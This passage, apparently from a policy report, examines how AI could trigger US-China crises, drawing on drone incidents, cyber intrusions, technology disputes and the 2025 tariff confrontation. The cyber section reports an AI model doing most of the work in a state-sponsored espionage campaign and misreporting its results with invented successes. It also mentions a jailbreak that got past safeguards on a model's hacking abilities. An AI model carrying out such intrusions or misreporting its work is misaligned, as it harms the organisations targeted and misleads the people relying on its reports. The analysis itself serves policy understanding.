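On 17 January 2026, a Chinese military drone entered the airspace over Pratas (Dongsha), a small island in the South China Sea that Taiwan garrisons. It arrived at 5.44 a.m. and left four minutes later, after Taiwan's military had broadcast a warning (Wu and Lee, 2026, *PLA drone enters airspace over Taiwan-controlled Dongsha Island*). The Chinese military called the flight routine and lawful training.

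The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, thinks this was possibly the first confirmed violation of Taiwan's airspace by the Chinese military in decades. Taiwan's defence minister had said in 2022 that such an intrusion, even by a drone, would count as an enemy "first strike", but Taiwan responded only with the warning, a protest and a higher state of alert. That looks like the restraint Lin-Greenberg would expect, but the drone was also too high or too far away for the island's air defences to reach. The institute thinks China probably chose a remote island to test Taiwan's response without provoking a fight.

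Private companies are sending uncrewed craft close to warships too. On 16 June 2026 a small sea drone belonging to Seasats, a Californian company, approached a Chinese destroyer about 65 miles northwest of the Philippine island of Luzon and filmed it. The company believes this was the first such footage by a private American firm, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026). Церковный adds that the drone cost about $240,000 and that Seasats says it has had many encounters with Chinese warships over the years. If a Seasats drone hit a destroyer, Washington might have to answer for a craft it had not sent, and Beijing might well not believe that Washington was uninvolved.

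### Who answers for an autonomous craft

The evidence for restraint covers only the loss of a machine, but a collision can also kill people. If an uncrewed Chinese aircraft struck an American patrol plane and killed its crew, American officers would be in the position of the three teams that all recommended strikes.

In a crisis set off by AI, officials would also want to know who had decided on the action that caused it. Earlier incidents are a poor guide to answering that question, because in each case the owner could account for what the craft had done, even if it chose not to. The glider of 2016 had just finished a route that the US Navy had programmed in advance, so the navy could say exactly where it had told the glider to go. A pilot on the ground flies a Predator and can be questioned afterwards. The balloon mostly drifted with the wind, which foreign meteorologists could check.

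Software determines some of an autonomous aircraft's movements. After a collision, the owner might have complete records of what the sensors detected and when the aircraft turned, and still not know why the software made it turn. Engineers could run the software again on the same data. If it produced the same turn, they would know the fault was repeatable, but a foreign government could say that someone had trained the software to behave that way. If it didn't, the engineers would have even less evidence of what caused the turn.

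Arms inspectors have had an easier task than anyone trying to establish why an AI system acted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutron emissions to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Any trained expert could check that measurement. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent, because methods for examining the inner workings of a model do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. If neutral experts might disagree about why a system acted, a rival government has little reason to accept the owner's account.

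In 1999 Pickering could explain each mistake that led to the embassy bombing, and Chinese officials still did not believe him. After a collision caused by an autonomous aircraft, an official might have to say that the aircraft had acted on its own and that nobody yet knew why. Some foreign officials would think the other military too competent to fail that way, as Chinese officials did in 1999. Others would suspect that the software was an excuse, since a government that wanted to harass foreign aircraft could send an autonomous drone and blame its software.

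In November 2026 Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. This could make it harder for a government to excuse a manoeuvre by an uncrewed craft by saying that no human had decided on it, since the government might be admitting that it had ignored the understanding. The other side might find it simpler to assume that a human had given the order.

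A government can accept responsibility before it knows the cause of an incident. Because it owns the aircraft, it can apologise and offer compensation while its engineers are still investigating. It can also stop flying that type of aircraft near the other side's forces until they have finished. Grounding the aircraft would probably be more convincing than a technical report, because the government gives up the use of them and the other side can see whether the flights have stopped. But it would become harder as each military came to rely on drones. If China grounded a type that it used in all its patrols around Taiwan, it would have to change the patrols, and its commanders would surely object.

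## Major cyber intrusions

Hackers linked to China have repeatedly broken into American government and company networks since 2001, and none of the known intrusions brought the two countries near war. These intrusions are a useful but limited precedent for an AI-enabled attack. In both cases the victim may not know who is responsible, and there are many more intrusions than crises to study. Since 2025, state-linked hackers have also used AI in some intrusions. But nearly all the known intrusions were spying, and it is unclear whether governments would be as patient with an attack that shut something down.

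### The personnel records and the agreement of 2015

In April 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on American federal employees, found intruders who had been in its network for about a year. They had taken the personnel files of 4.2 million people and the background investigations of 21.5 million. Applicants for a security clearance must describe their debts, foreign contacts and drug use, so the files could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to recruit or blackmail. The CIA pulled some officers out of Beijing as a precaution.

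In June, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect". He also said American agencies would have done the same given the chance. The Obama administration never formally blamed the Chinese government, which denied involvement and later described the theft as an ordinary crime.

Obama was angrier about the theft of trade secrets from companies. He called it "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, and his officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions. During Xi's visit in September 2015, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. They also promised to promptly answer each other's requests for information about malicious activity, and to hold a high-level dialogue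 twice a year to review the answers. Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* quotes a further promise to share the results of investigations where appropriate.

The agreement did not restrict spying on governments, so it would not have prohibited the theft of the personnel records. Obama was doubtful even about the commercial part. "Are words followed by action?" he asked, with Xi standing beside him, Loop Nauru reported.

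China apparently kept to its 2015 agreement with the United States on commercial hacking for a while. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that the successful intrusions it detected by Chinese groups had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10. However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the military and American pressure, including the indictment of Chinese officers in 2014, had also contributed. Some of the decline may also be due to hackers becoming better at avoiding detection.

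The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement, and the next month American prosecutors charged two men linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign of theft from companies. The agreement probably reduced commercial theft for two or three years at most, and the threat of sanctions before an important visit may have caused much of that reduction.

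The promise to answer requests for information is a precedent for the AI incident channel. The two governments held three meetings of the dialogue before Obama left office and one meeting of a successor dialogue in 2017, under Trump. Requests for help work best when both governments want to catch the culprit, and neither will help investigate its own spies. An AI accident would fall between these cases, because the government responsible would want to stop the damage but might also have secrets to protect.

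### Microsoft Exchange, 2021

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a state-sponsored group operating from China had been exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software, for about two months. Other hackers then rushed to exploit the same flaws before owners could fix them, and the number of victims grew to tens of thousands of organisations, many of them small businesses and local governments. Most had nothing that an intelligence service would want, but the intruders had left many of the victims' servers open to anyone else. In April the FBI got a court's permission to clean up hundreds of these servers without asking the owners first.

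On 19 July, four and a half months after Microsoft had pointed to China, Washington blamed hackers affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. It had used the time partly to gather allies, and the European Union, Britain and NATO joined in criticising China the same day. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the accusation a fabrication. The United States imposed no sanctions over the attack. In July 2025 Italian police arrested one of two men whom American prosecutors accused of taking part.

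### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft exposed a Chinese hacking group that it named Volt Typhoon, and the United States and four allies issued a joint warning about it. Some victims were on Guam, whose American bases would be important in a war over Taiwan. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had been inside some networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water companies. Many of these held little worth stealing, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war.

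The United States responded with public warnings and a December 2023 operation that disabled the KV botnet, a network of hijacked devices that the group used to hide its traffic. According to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026), the botnet had been active since at least February 2022, and a sister network has more than doubled in size since the operation.

A Chinese government body claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang and that American agencies had invented the link to China. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, a Chinese official had made indirect remarks that the Americans took as an admission that China was responsible, and as a warning about their support for Taiwan. If the Americans understood correctly, their suspicion was of some use to Beijing, because access they didn't know about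 could not deter them.

### Salt Typhoon

In the autumn of 2024, American officials confirmed that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of several American phone companies. By the end of the year they had counted at least nine. The hackers took records of who called whom for many people, mostly around Washington, and listened to some calls. They also reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, which could have shown China which of its agents the FBI was watching. Their reported targets included the phones of Donald Trump and his running mate, JD Vance.

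The hackers had probably been inside the networks for a year or more before anyone noticed. China denied involvement. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a company in Sichuan for its part in the campaign. That December, the Financial Times reported that Washington had shelved plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security because it did not want to upset a trade truce.

### The usual response

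| Intrusion | Undetected for | From discovery to public blame | Main American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel records | About a year | About two months, and never formally | None aimed at this theft |
| Exchange | About two months | Microsoft at once; the government after four and a half months | Joint statement, FBI clean-up, later criminal charges |
| Volt Typhoon | Up to five years or more | Unclear; Microsoft and five governments in May 2023 | Warnings, botnet disabled |
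| Salt Typhoon | Probably a year or more | A few months at most | Sanctions on a company |

Attribution was slow in these cases mainly because nobody knew about the intrusions. Once the victims had found them, suspicion usually fell on China within weeks or months. Governments could take that long because the hackers were copying files, not breaking anything. A cyberattack that caused a blackout would be noticed at once, which would remove the longest delay, but identifying a suspect could still take weeks, and leaders would have to wait during the outage.

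China denied each accusation, and the United States responded with legal, financial and technical measures. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, as part of an effort that also involved the State and Treasury departments. Few of the accused are likely to stand trial in the United States, because China does not extradite its citizens. Disabling hackers' equipment has a more immediate effect. In 2024 the United States disabled a botnet of more than 200,000 devices run by hackers working for Beijing. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* reports that the hackers tried to stop the FBI but failed. The incident did not lead to a wider confrontation.

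In August 2026 the United States seized internet domains belonging to QTFY, a group that worked for a private Chinese company. Its customers included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military, according to Uren, and it had supported the government since at least 2018. Its targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate (GovTech Review's *US DoJ and FBI seize Chinese hacking platforms*, 2026). Xi's state visit to Washington went ahead a month later. Uren describes a cycle in which Americans discover and disrupt Chinese networks and the Chinese rebuild them.

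There was no known military response to any of these intrusions. American agencies may have retaliated secretly, in which case the public record makes Washington look more passive than it was. In 2025 China accused the National Security Agency of hacking the Asian Winter Games and the centre that keeps China's official time.

### Why governments put up with spying

The simplest reason is that both sides spy on each other. Clapper could hardly call the theft of the personnel records an outrage after saying that his own agencies would have liked to do the same. Trump, whose own phone Chinese hackers had reportedly targeted, told Fox News in November 2026, "We spy on China; they spy on us", and thought that the Americans were better at it. Metro TV's *Menurut Trump, AS dan Tiongkok Saling Memata-matai* (2026) reports that he saw no point in asking Beijing to stop.

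A victim of spying also has no deadline for responding. Nobody has died, and a counterattack would not get the stolen files back. The victim might also lose its own hidden access to the other side by striking back. Governments may even get used to a very high level of spying. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, found on a visit to Taiwan in July 2026 that people mentioned 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day against government networks without much alarm (Lee (2026), in *Dark models*). Lee calls this industrial-scale espionage, but says it remains espionage as long as the hackers switch nothing off.

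Access to a power grid or a water system is harder to accept because an intruder can use the same foothold to read documents or to cause a blackout, and the victim cannot tell which it will do. Engineers could find and close the foothold at any time, so in a crisis the intruder may want to use it before they do. A victim that suspects a foothold may treat every failure as the beginning of an attack. Neither side could easily verify a promise to withdraw.

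Washington responded to Volt Typhoon about as mildly as it had to spying, although its language was much stronger. The hackers had not disrupted anything, and American officials believed the hackers would do so only in a crisis or war. The case is good evidence that the United States will tolerate such access when it discovers it in peacetime, but not evidence of how Washington would react if the hackers used it.

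The closest evidence on that comes from a Russian attack in 2017, when military hackers released destructive software called NotPetya against Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and caused damage that a White House official put at about $10 billion. The United States publicly blamed Russia eight months later and imposed sanctions, but it did not use force, even though the attack had destroyed data and disrupted hospitals and shipping. However, the damage was mostly commercial and had ended by the time governments agreed on who was responsible.

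A government also might not tolerate the theft of a very advanced AI model as it does ordinary spying, because it could see the theft as a sudden shift in power. Such shifts make preventive attack tempting. The theft of the personnel records was a serious loss, but nobody thought it would change who could win a war. There have already been suspicions of Chinese access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

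### The first campaigns run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude model to break into other organisations' networks. It called them GTG-1002 and said that the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

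Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from examining a network to breaking into it and the choice of what data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. If people supply only 10 to 20 percent of the effort, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude exaggerated its successes and sometimes made them up, such as by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

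Anthropic took ten days to establish the extent of the campaign. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings in November. This was much faster than in the earlier cases because the attackers, unusually, were using a service whose owner could see what they were doing. But Anthropic's report doesn't explain how the company connected the group to the Chinese state, so Beijing could easily have dismissed the accusation as unproven.

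Other AI-assisted campaigns followed in 2026. In June researchers at the security company Hunt.io found one in which Chinese hackers used Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. They took employee data from a Thai government system and credentials from an Afghan one, and attacked a chemical manufacturer and a telecommunications firm in Taiwan. They had so far only done reconnaissance on their American targets, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026).

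According to Lee, up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwan's government for four days in early July. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The Israeli company that described the attack could not determine which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion and reported no disruption, but did not name a culprit. Although the agents also targeted energy companies, Taiwan reacted much as governments had to earlier spying.

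The most serious American cases so far involve ARTEX, the open-source tool behind the FBI's November warning. In October the security company CrowdStrike said a group connected to China had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. On 4 December The New York Times reported that American officials had become more confident that China-linked hackers were behind breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department (IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026)). The breaches affected an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information and the FBI's national crime database. It is unclear how much damage the hackers did.

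The reaction has resembled those to earlier intrusions. The Chinese embassy accused unnamed people of using cybersecurity "to smear China". No American agency had publicly confirmed who was responsible by that evening, and Democrats in Congress asked for better defences, not retaliation. The first signs had pointed to China a month earlier, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), but Trump still went to Shenzhen to meet Xi.

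### What AI changes

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the American agency that protects civilian networks, says that tools like ARTEX let attackers work faster and at larger scale but exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before. The standard defences therefore still work, but defenders have less time to apply them.

A larger spying campaign carries a greater risk of escalation because it has more chances to disable something important by accident, which the victim could mistake for sabotage. If one attempted intrusion in a thousand caused such an accident, a campaign against 30 organisations, like that of GTG-1002, would have about a 3 percent chance of causing at least one, and a campaign against 200 would have about an 18 percent chance. The real rate is unknown, and it might rise if AI agents work in unfamiliar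 systems with little supervision.

AI is also increasing the number of people who can carry out such attacks. CyberScoop reported that by September 2026 Anthropic thought state hackers had lost their advantage in skill over lone criminals. One group that Anthropic had caught producing hacking tools consisted of Chinese undergraduates. China's intelligence services already buy much of their hacking from private companies, which makes it hard to say where the state's responsibility ends. If students and criminals can now do similar work, more of Beijing's denials will be true, but Washington will be no better able to tell which.

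Constantin reports that, according to Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, hackers who use the new AI tools gain speed but give up stealth and depth. Volt Typhoon needed stealth and depth rather than speed, since it wanted to stay hidden for years. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) suggests that the traces an AI tool leaves may help defenders notice an attack sooner, but when the tool is public, those traces identify the tool and not the person using it. Anthropic could follow GTG-1002 through its own records because the group used Anthropic's model, but nobody has such records when attackers run an open model on their own computers.

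The old intrusions are a very good precedent for AI-enabled spying, because it is the same activity with faster tools and the governments have so far responded in the same way. They are much less useful as a guide to a blackout. They are also a poor guide to an accident, because in every case above people had decided to break in. Beijing's denials since 2015 would give Washington one more reason to doubt a Chinese claim that an AI agent had escaped by accident.

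## Disputes over technology companies

A crisis over technology restrictions, the fourth kind that AI could trigger, has precedents. Since 2018 the United States has acted against several Chinese technology companies, and China has often retaliated, sometimes against a third country. None of these disputes came close to fighting, but in one of them China jailed two Canadians for almost three years.

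### Huawei and the two Michaels

On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou as she changed planes in Vancouver. She was the chief financial officer of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and the daughter of its founder. A New York court had issued a warrant for her that August. Prosecutors accused her of misleading HSBC in 2013 about Huawei's control of a company that did business in Iran, which put the bank at risk of breaking American sanctions.

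Trump and Xi had dinner in Buenos Aires the same day and agreed to a truce in their tariff war. John Bolton, the national security adviser, later said he had known about the arrest in advance. White House officials said Trump had not, which Chinese leaders had reason to doubt.

On 10 December China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, and Michael Spavor, who organised trips to North Korea, and later charged both with spying. Chinese officials said the cases had nothing to do with Meng, but their own statements suggested a link. China's ambassador in Ottawa wrote of "self-defence" in January 2019, and in June 2020 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that ending Meng's case could make it easier to resolve the Canadians' situation.

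Canada maintained that the extradition was a matter for its courts. Trump weakened that position on 11 December 2018 by telling Reuters he would intervene if it helped him get a trade deal. China still directed most of its punishment at Canada. A Chinese court changed another Canadian's 15-year sentence for drug smuggling to death after a one-day retrial, and China stopped buying canola seed from two of Canada's largest exporters. The United States and China signed a trade deal in January 2020 while all three people were still in custody or on bail.

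Canada's justice minister had the legal power to end the extradition case at any time, as 19 prominent Canadians pointed out in June 2020. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau refused to end it because he thought that giving in would put more Canadians at risk of detention. His reasoning was sound, but it shows that leaving the case to the courts was partly a political choice, and Beijing treated it as one.

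The case ended on 24 September 2021 with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspended the charges against Meng and would later drop them if she kept to its terms. Meng accepted a statement that she had told the bank untrue things, but pleaded not guilty. The United States withdrew its extradition request and she flew home. China released Kovrig and Spavor the same day, officially on bail for medical reasons. The White House denied that this was an exchange, but confirmed that Biden and Xi had each raised the cases in a call two weeks earlier. As with the 2001 letter, each government could keep its own account of what it had agreed to.

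The export restrictions Washington placed on Huawei in May 2019 were a separate matter and stayed in force after Meng went home.

### ZTE, TikTok and Nexperia

The dispute over ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, was much shorter. The company had pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred it from buying American parts for seven years. ZTE shut down its main operations within weeks. In May Trump announced that he and Xi were working to save the company, and in June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July. China may have retaliated by withholding approval for the American chipmaker Qualcomm to buy a Dutch rival, NXP. The purchase collapsed that month, but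 Beijing denied any link to the trade dispute.

The dispute over TikTok took far longer to resolve. In August 2020 Trump ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business. Two weeks later China added recommendation algorithms, TikTok's main asset, to its export controls, which gave Beijing a veto over any sale that included them. The 2020 order did not lead to a sale, but in 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it by 19 January 2025. After returning to office, Trump repeatedly told officials not to enforce the law. A deal was close in April 2025 until he announced new tariffs and China withheld its approval. New investors took majority control of the American business in January 2026, leaving ByteDance with just under 20 percent.

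The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, began on 29 September 2025, when Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. The next day the Dutch government took powers to block Nexperia's decisions. It said it feared that the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, but court papers showed that American officials had told it in June that he would probably have to be replaced if Nexperia wanted an exemption. China stopped exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers on three continents began to run short of chips. After Trump and Xi agreed a wider truce that also covered rare earths, Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year, China let some exports resume and the Dutch suspended their order. The company's Dutch and Chinese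 units remained in dispute.

### Two American models, June 2026

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 barring all foreign nationals from two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the order was so broad that it had to shut off both models for everyone, and it did so that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

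There are two accounts of why the White House imposed export limits on Anthropic. Officials told the company that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that kept Fable's users from Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in a narrow case and could get similar results from rival models that the government had not restricted. But *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. It is unclear which group this was, how it gained access or how the White House found out. Anthropic had caught Chinese state-sponsored hackers, GTG-1002, misusing Claude in 2025, which makes the suspicion plausible but is not evidence for it.

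An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company about the controls. If so, the government acted partly on a suspicion that it had not discussed with Anthropic, whose records would have been the best way to check it.

The Commerce Department soon allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and access returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

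This dispute was between the US government and Anthropic, an American company, so it never became a crisis with China. Anthropic already prohibited use of its models from inside China, and the people who lost access were Americans and customers in friendly countries. The dispute does show how fast such a restriction can take effect, since a company can switch off a model in an evening, while ZTE took a few weeks to run out of parts.

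### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Washington to allow more sales to China. In January 2026 he won Trump's approval to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. Few orders followed, partly because Beijing restricted purchases.

On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was passing information to Beijing. The two Huangs are not related. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies accusations of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump said on 8 November that the FBI was investigating. Jensen Huang resigned four days later, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), an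 Associated Press report. The AP could not independently confirm the newspaper's account, and Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security.

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the allegation groundless and "a smear against China", as quoted in Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). The state-owned Global Times wrote of people "firing shots from the shadows" whenever relations improve, according to ABC News' *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The Global Times thus blamed unnamed saboteurs rather than Trump, much as Chinese leaders in 1999 blamed "rogue elements" rather than Clinton.

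Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, the day after Trump publicly asked it to. Trump said that, according to the attorney general, officials had nothing to suggest that Huang had broken the law (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). But Trump could not end the matter for Congress, and on 1 December House members questioned Huang for about 12 hours. He told them he did not believe that Alice Huang was a spy or that he had given her sensitive information (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). Two days later he told a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the Democrat in line to lead the House Foreign Affairs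 Committee from January, called this "only the beginning" (ABC News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers*, 2026).

### The chip rule and the summit

During the scandal, Washington closed a gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms of the rule, which the Commerce Department made public on 16 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small number for a company training a leading model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until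 mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials fear the chips will be diverted from there to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt.

The uproar over smuggling may well have affected the timing of the rule, but the scandal did not create it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as long awaited before it came out. The Commerce Department's announcement, BIS (2026), included the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

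China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It had also protested in October, when Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI (People's Daily Online, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

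The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. American officials had said beforehand that Trump did not plan to bring up Nvidia (Stan 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Bessent said afterwards that the spying allegations had not come up (Lawder and Chiacu). He described the discussion of trade as "robust" but gave no details, so it is not known whether the two leaders discussed the chip rule.

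### Who can end a dispute

| Measure | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Meng's arrest | 1,028 days | American prosecutors made a deal with her |
| ZTE's ban | 88 days | Commerce Department lifted it after Trump stepped in |
| TikTok's forced sale | About five and a half years | ByteDance sold control after both governments agreed |
| Dutch order on Nexperia | 50 days | The Dutch minister suspended it after the Trump–Xi truce |
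| Ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | Commerce Department lifted it |

The three short disputes were over orders that a minister or department could cancel, while the two long ones involved courts or a legislature. Five cases cannot establish a rule, but the reason for the difference seems clear enough. A president who cancels an export order has to defend only that decision, but one who interferes with a prosecution or ignores a statute is also accused of undermining the rule of law. Leaders can sometimes intervene anyway, as Trump did with TikTok, and this makes it harder for the other side to believe them when they say they cannot.

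If Washington blacklisted a leading Chinese AI developer, the two presidents could undo the damage fairly quickly. A criminal case against the developer's executives, for smuggling chips or stealing a model, would be much harder to stop. Congressional hearings would also be outside the president's control, and could raise new accusations while diplomats were trying to settle earlier ones.

Third countries would almost certainly be drawn into a crisis set off by AI. Canada suffered more than the United States did over Meng, and the Dutch government faced both an American rule and a Chinese export ban. The data centres covered by the November rule are outside both the United States and China. China might punish Malaysia for enforcing the rule strictly, and the United States might cut off Malaysia's supply of chips if it did not. China has reason to put pressure on the weaker country, because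 confronting the United States would do China more harm.

Detentions are less certain. None is documented in the AI disputes of 2026, and in the Huawei case China detained the two Canadians only after the arrest of someone it badly wanted back. But Chinese officials have that precedent in mind. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that Washington would use one of them as a bargaining chip. An arrest would turn a commercial dispute into one about getting people home. That took 11 days in 2001, when China held all the captives and had not charged them with a crime, but almost three years in the Huawei case, when there were charges on both sides.

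Leaders could also keep the dispute off their agenda, as they did with the spying allegations in Shenzhen. Both men had reason to stay silent, since Xi's government had already denied the charge and Trump wanted Huang back at Nvidia. This approach works as long as neither side loses much by waiting. A Chinese laboratory that stood to lose most of its computing power in February could not wait and would press Beijing to act before then.

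Governments could be patient in all these cases because nobody thought that what happened to ZTE, TikTok or Nexperia would decide who won a war. Some American officials saw Huawei's equipment as a serious security threat, but not one that would become irreversible within months. If Chinese leaders believed that a restriction would leave them permanently behind in AI, the dispute would start to resemble the crises over a feared breakthrough, and the history of company disputes would be much less reassuring.

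## The 2025 tariff and rare-earth confrontation

In 2025 the United States and China twice came close to cutting off trade that each badly needed, and both times they pulled back within weeks. Neither government moved military forces, so the confrontation was at most a near crisis by the 2006 definition. It would be a crisis under the Quincy Institute's newer definition, which counts major economic damage.

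### Spring: 145 percent and 125 percent

Trump had already imposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over the fentanyl trade when he announced new tariffs on most of the world on 2 April. The rates below are in addition to older duties.

| Date in 2025 | New American tariffs on Chinese goods | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 54% (fentanyl 20, new 34) | |
| 4 April | | 34%, and export licensing for seven rare earths |
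| 8 April | 104% (adds 50) | |
| 9 April | 145% (adds 41) | 84%, announced before the last American increase |
| 11 April | | 125% |
| 12 May, Geneva | 30% | 10% |

On 11 April Beijing said it would ignore any further American tariff increases, because at these rates American goods no longer had a market in China. This showed some restraint, but Beijing gave up nothing, since raising a tariff on goods that nobody is buying has no effect. Bessent called the result an "embargo", and the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Statement on US-China Trade Talks in Geneva* (2025) used the same word when it welcomed the end of it.

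The tariff escalation ended after a weekend of talks in Geneva. Each side removed 91 percentage points of tariffs, suspended another 24 for 90 days and kept 10, according to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Between the United States and China on Trade Negotiations* (2025) and the Chinese commerce ministry's account in China Daily (2025). The fentanyl tariff stayed, as the law firm Fredrikson (2025) pointed out, so the American total was 30 percent. The statement also named Vice Premier He Lifeng to continue the talks for China, and Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, to continue them for the United States.

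The two governments soon disagreed over whether the Geneva agreement covered rare earths. China had promised to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures "taken against the United States since April 2, 2025". American officials took this to include the licensing of rare-earth exports. But the licensing rules applied to exports to every country, so Beijing could say they were not aimed at the United States. China issued licences slowly, and at the end of May Trump accused it of violating the agreement. Washington restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane.

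Ambiguous wording freed the American crew in 2001, in a dispute over how to describe a past event. The wording agreed in Geneva, by contrast, left unclear what Chinese officials would do the following week, and American manufacturers learned almost immediately how Beijing had interpreted it.

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June. On 9 and 10 June their negotiators met in London, where China agreed to approve licences faster and the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions. The negotiators met again in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025). In August the two governments extended the tariff truce until 10 November.

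### From the mine to the car factory

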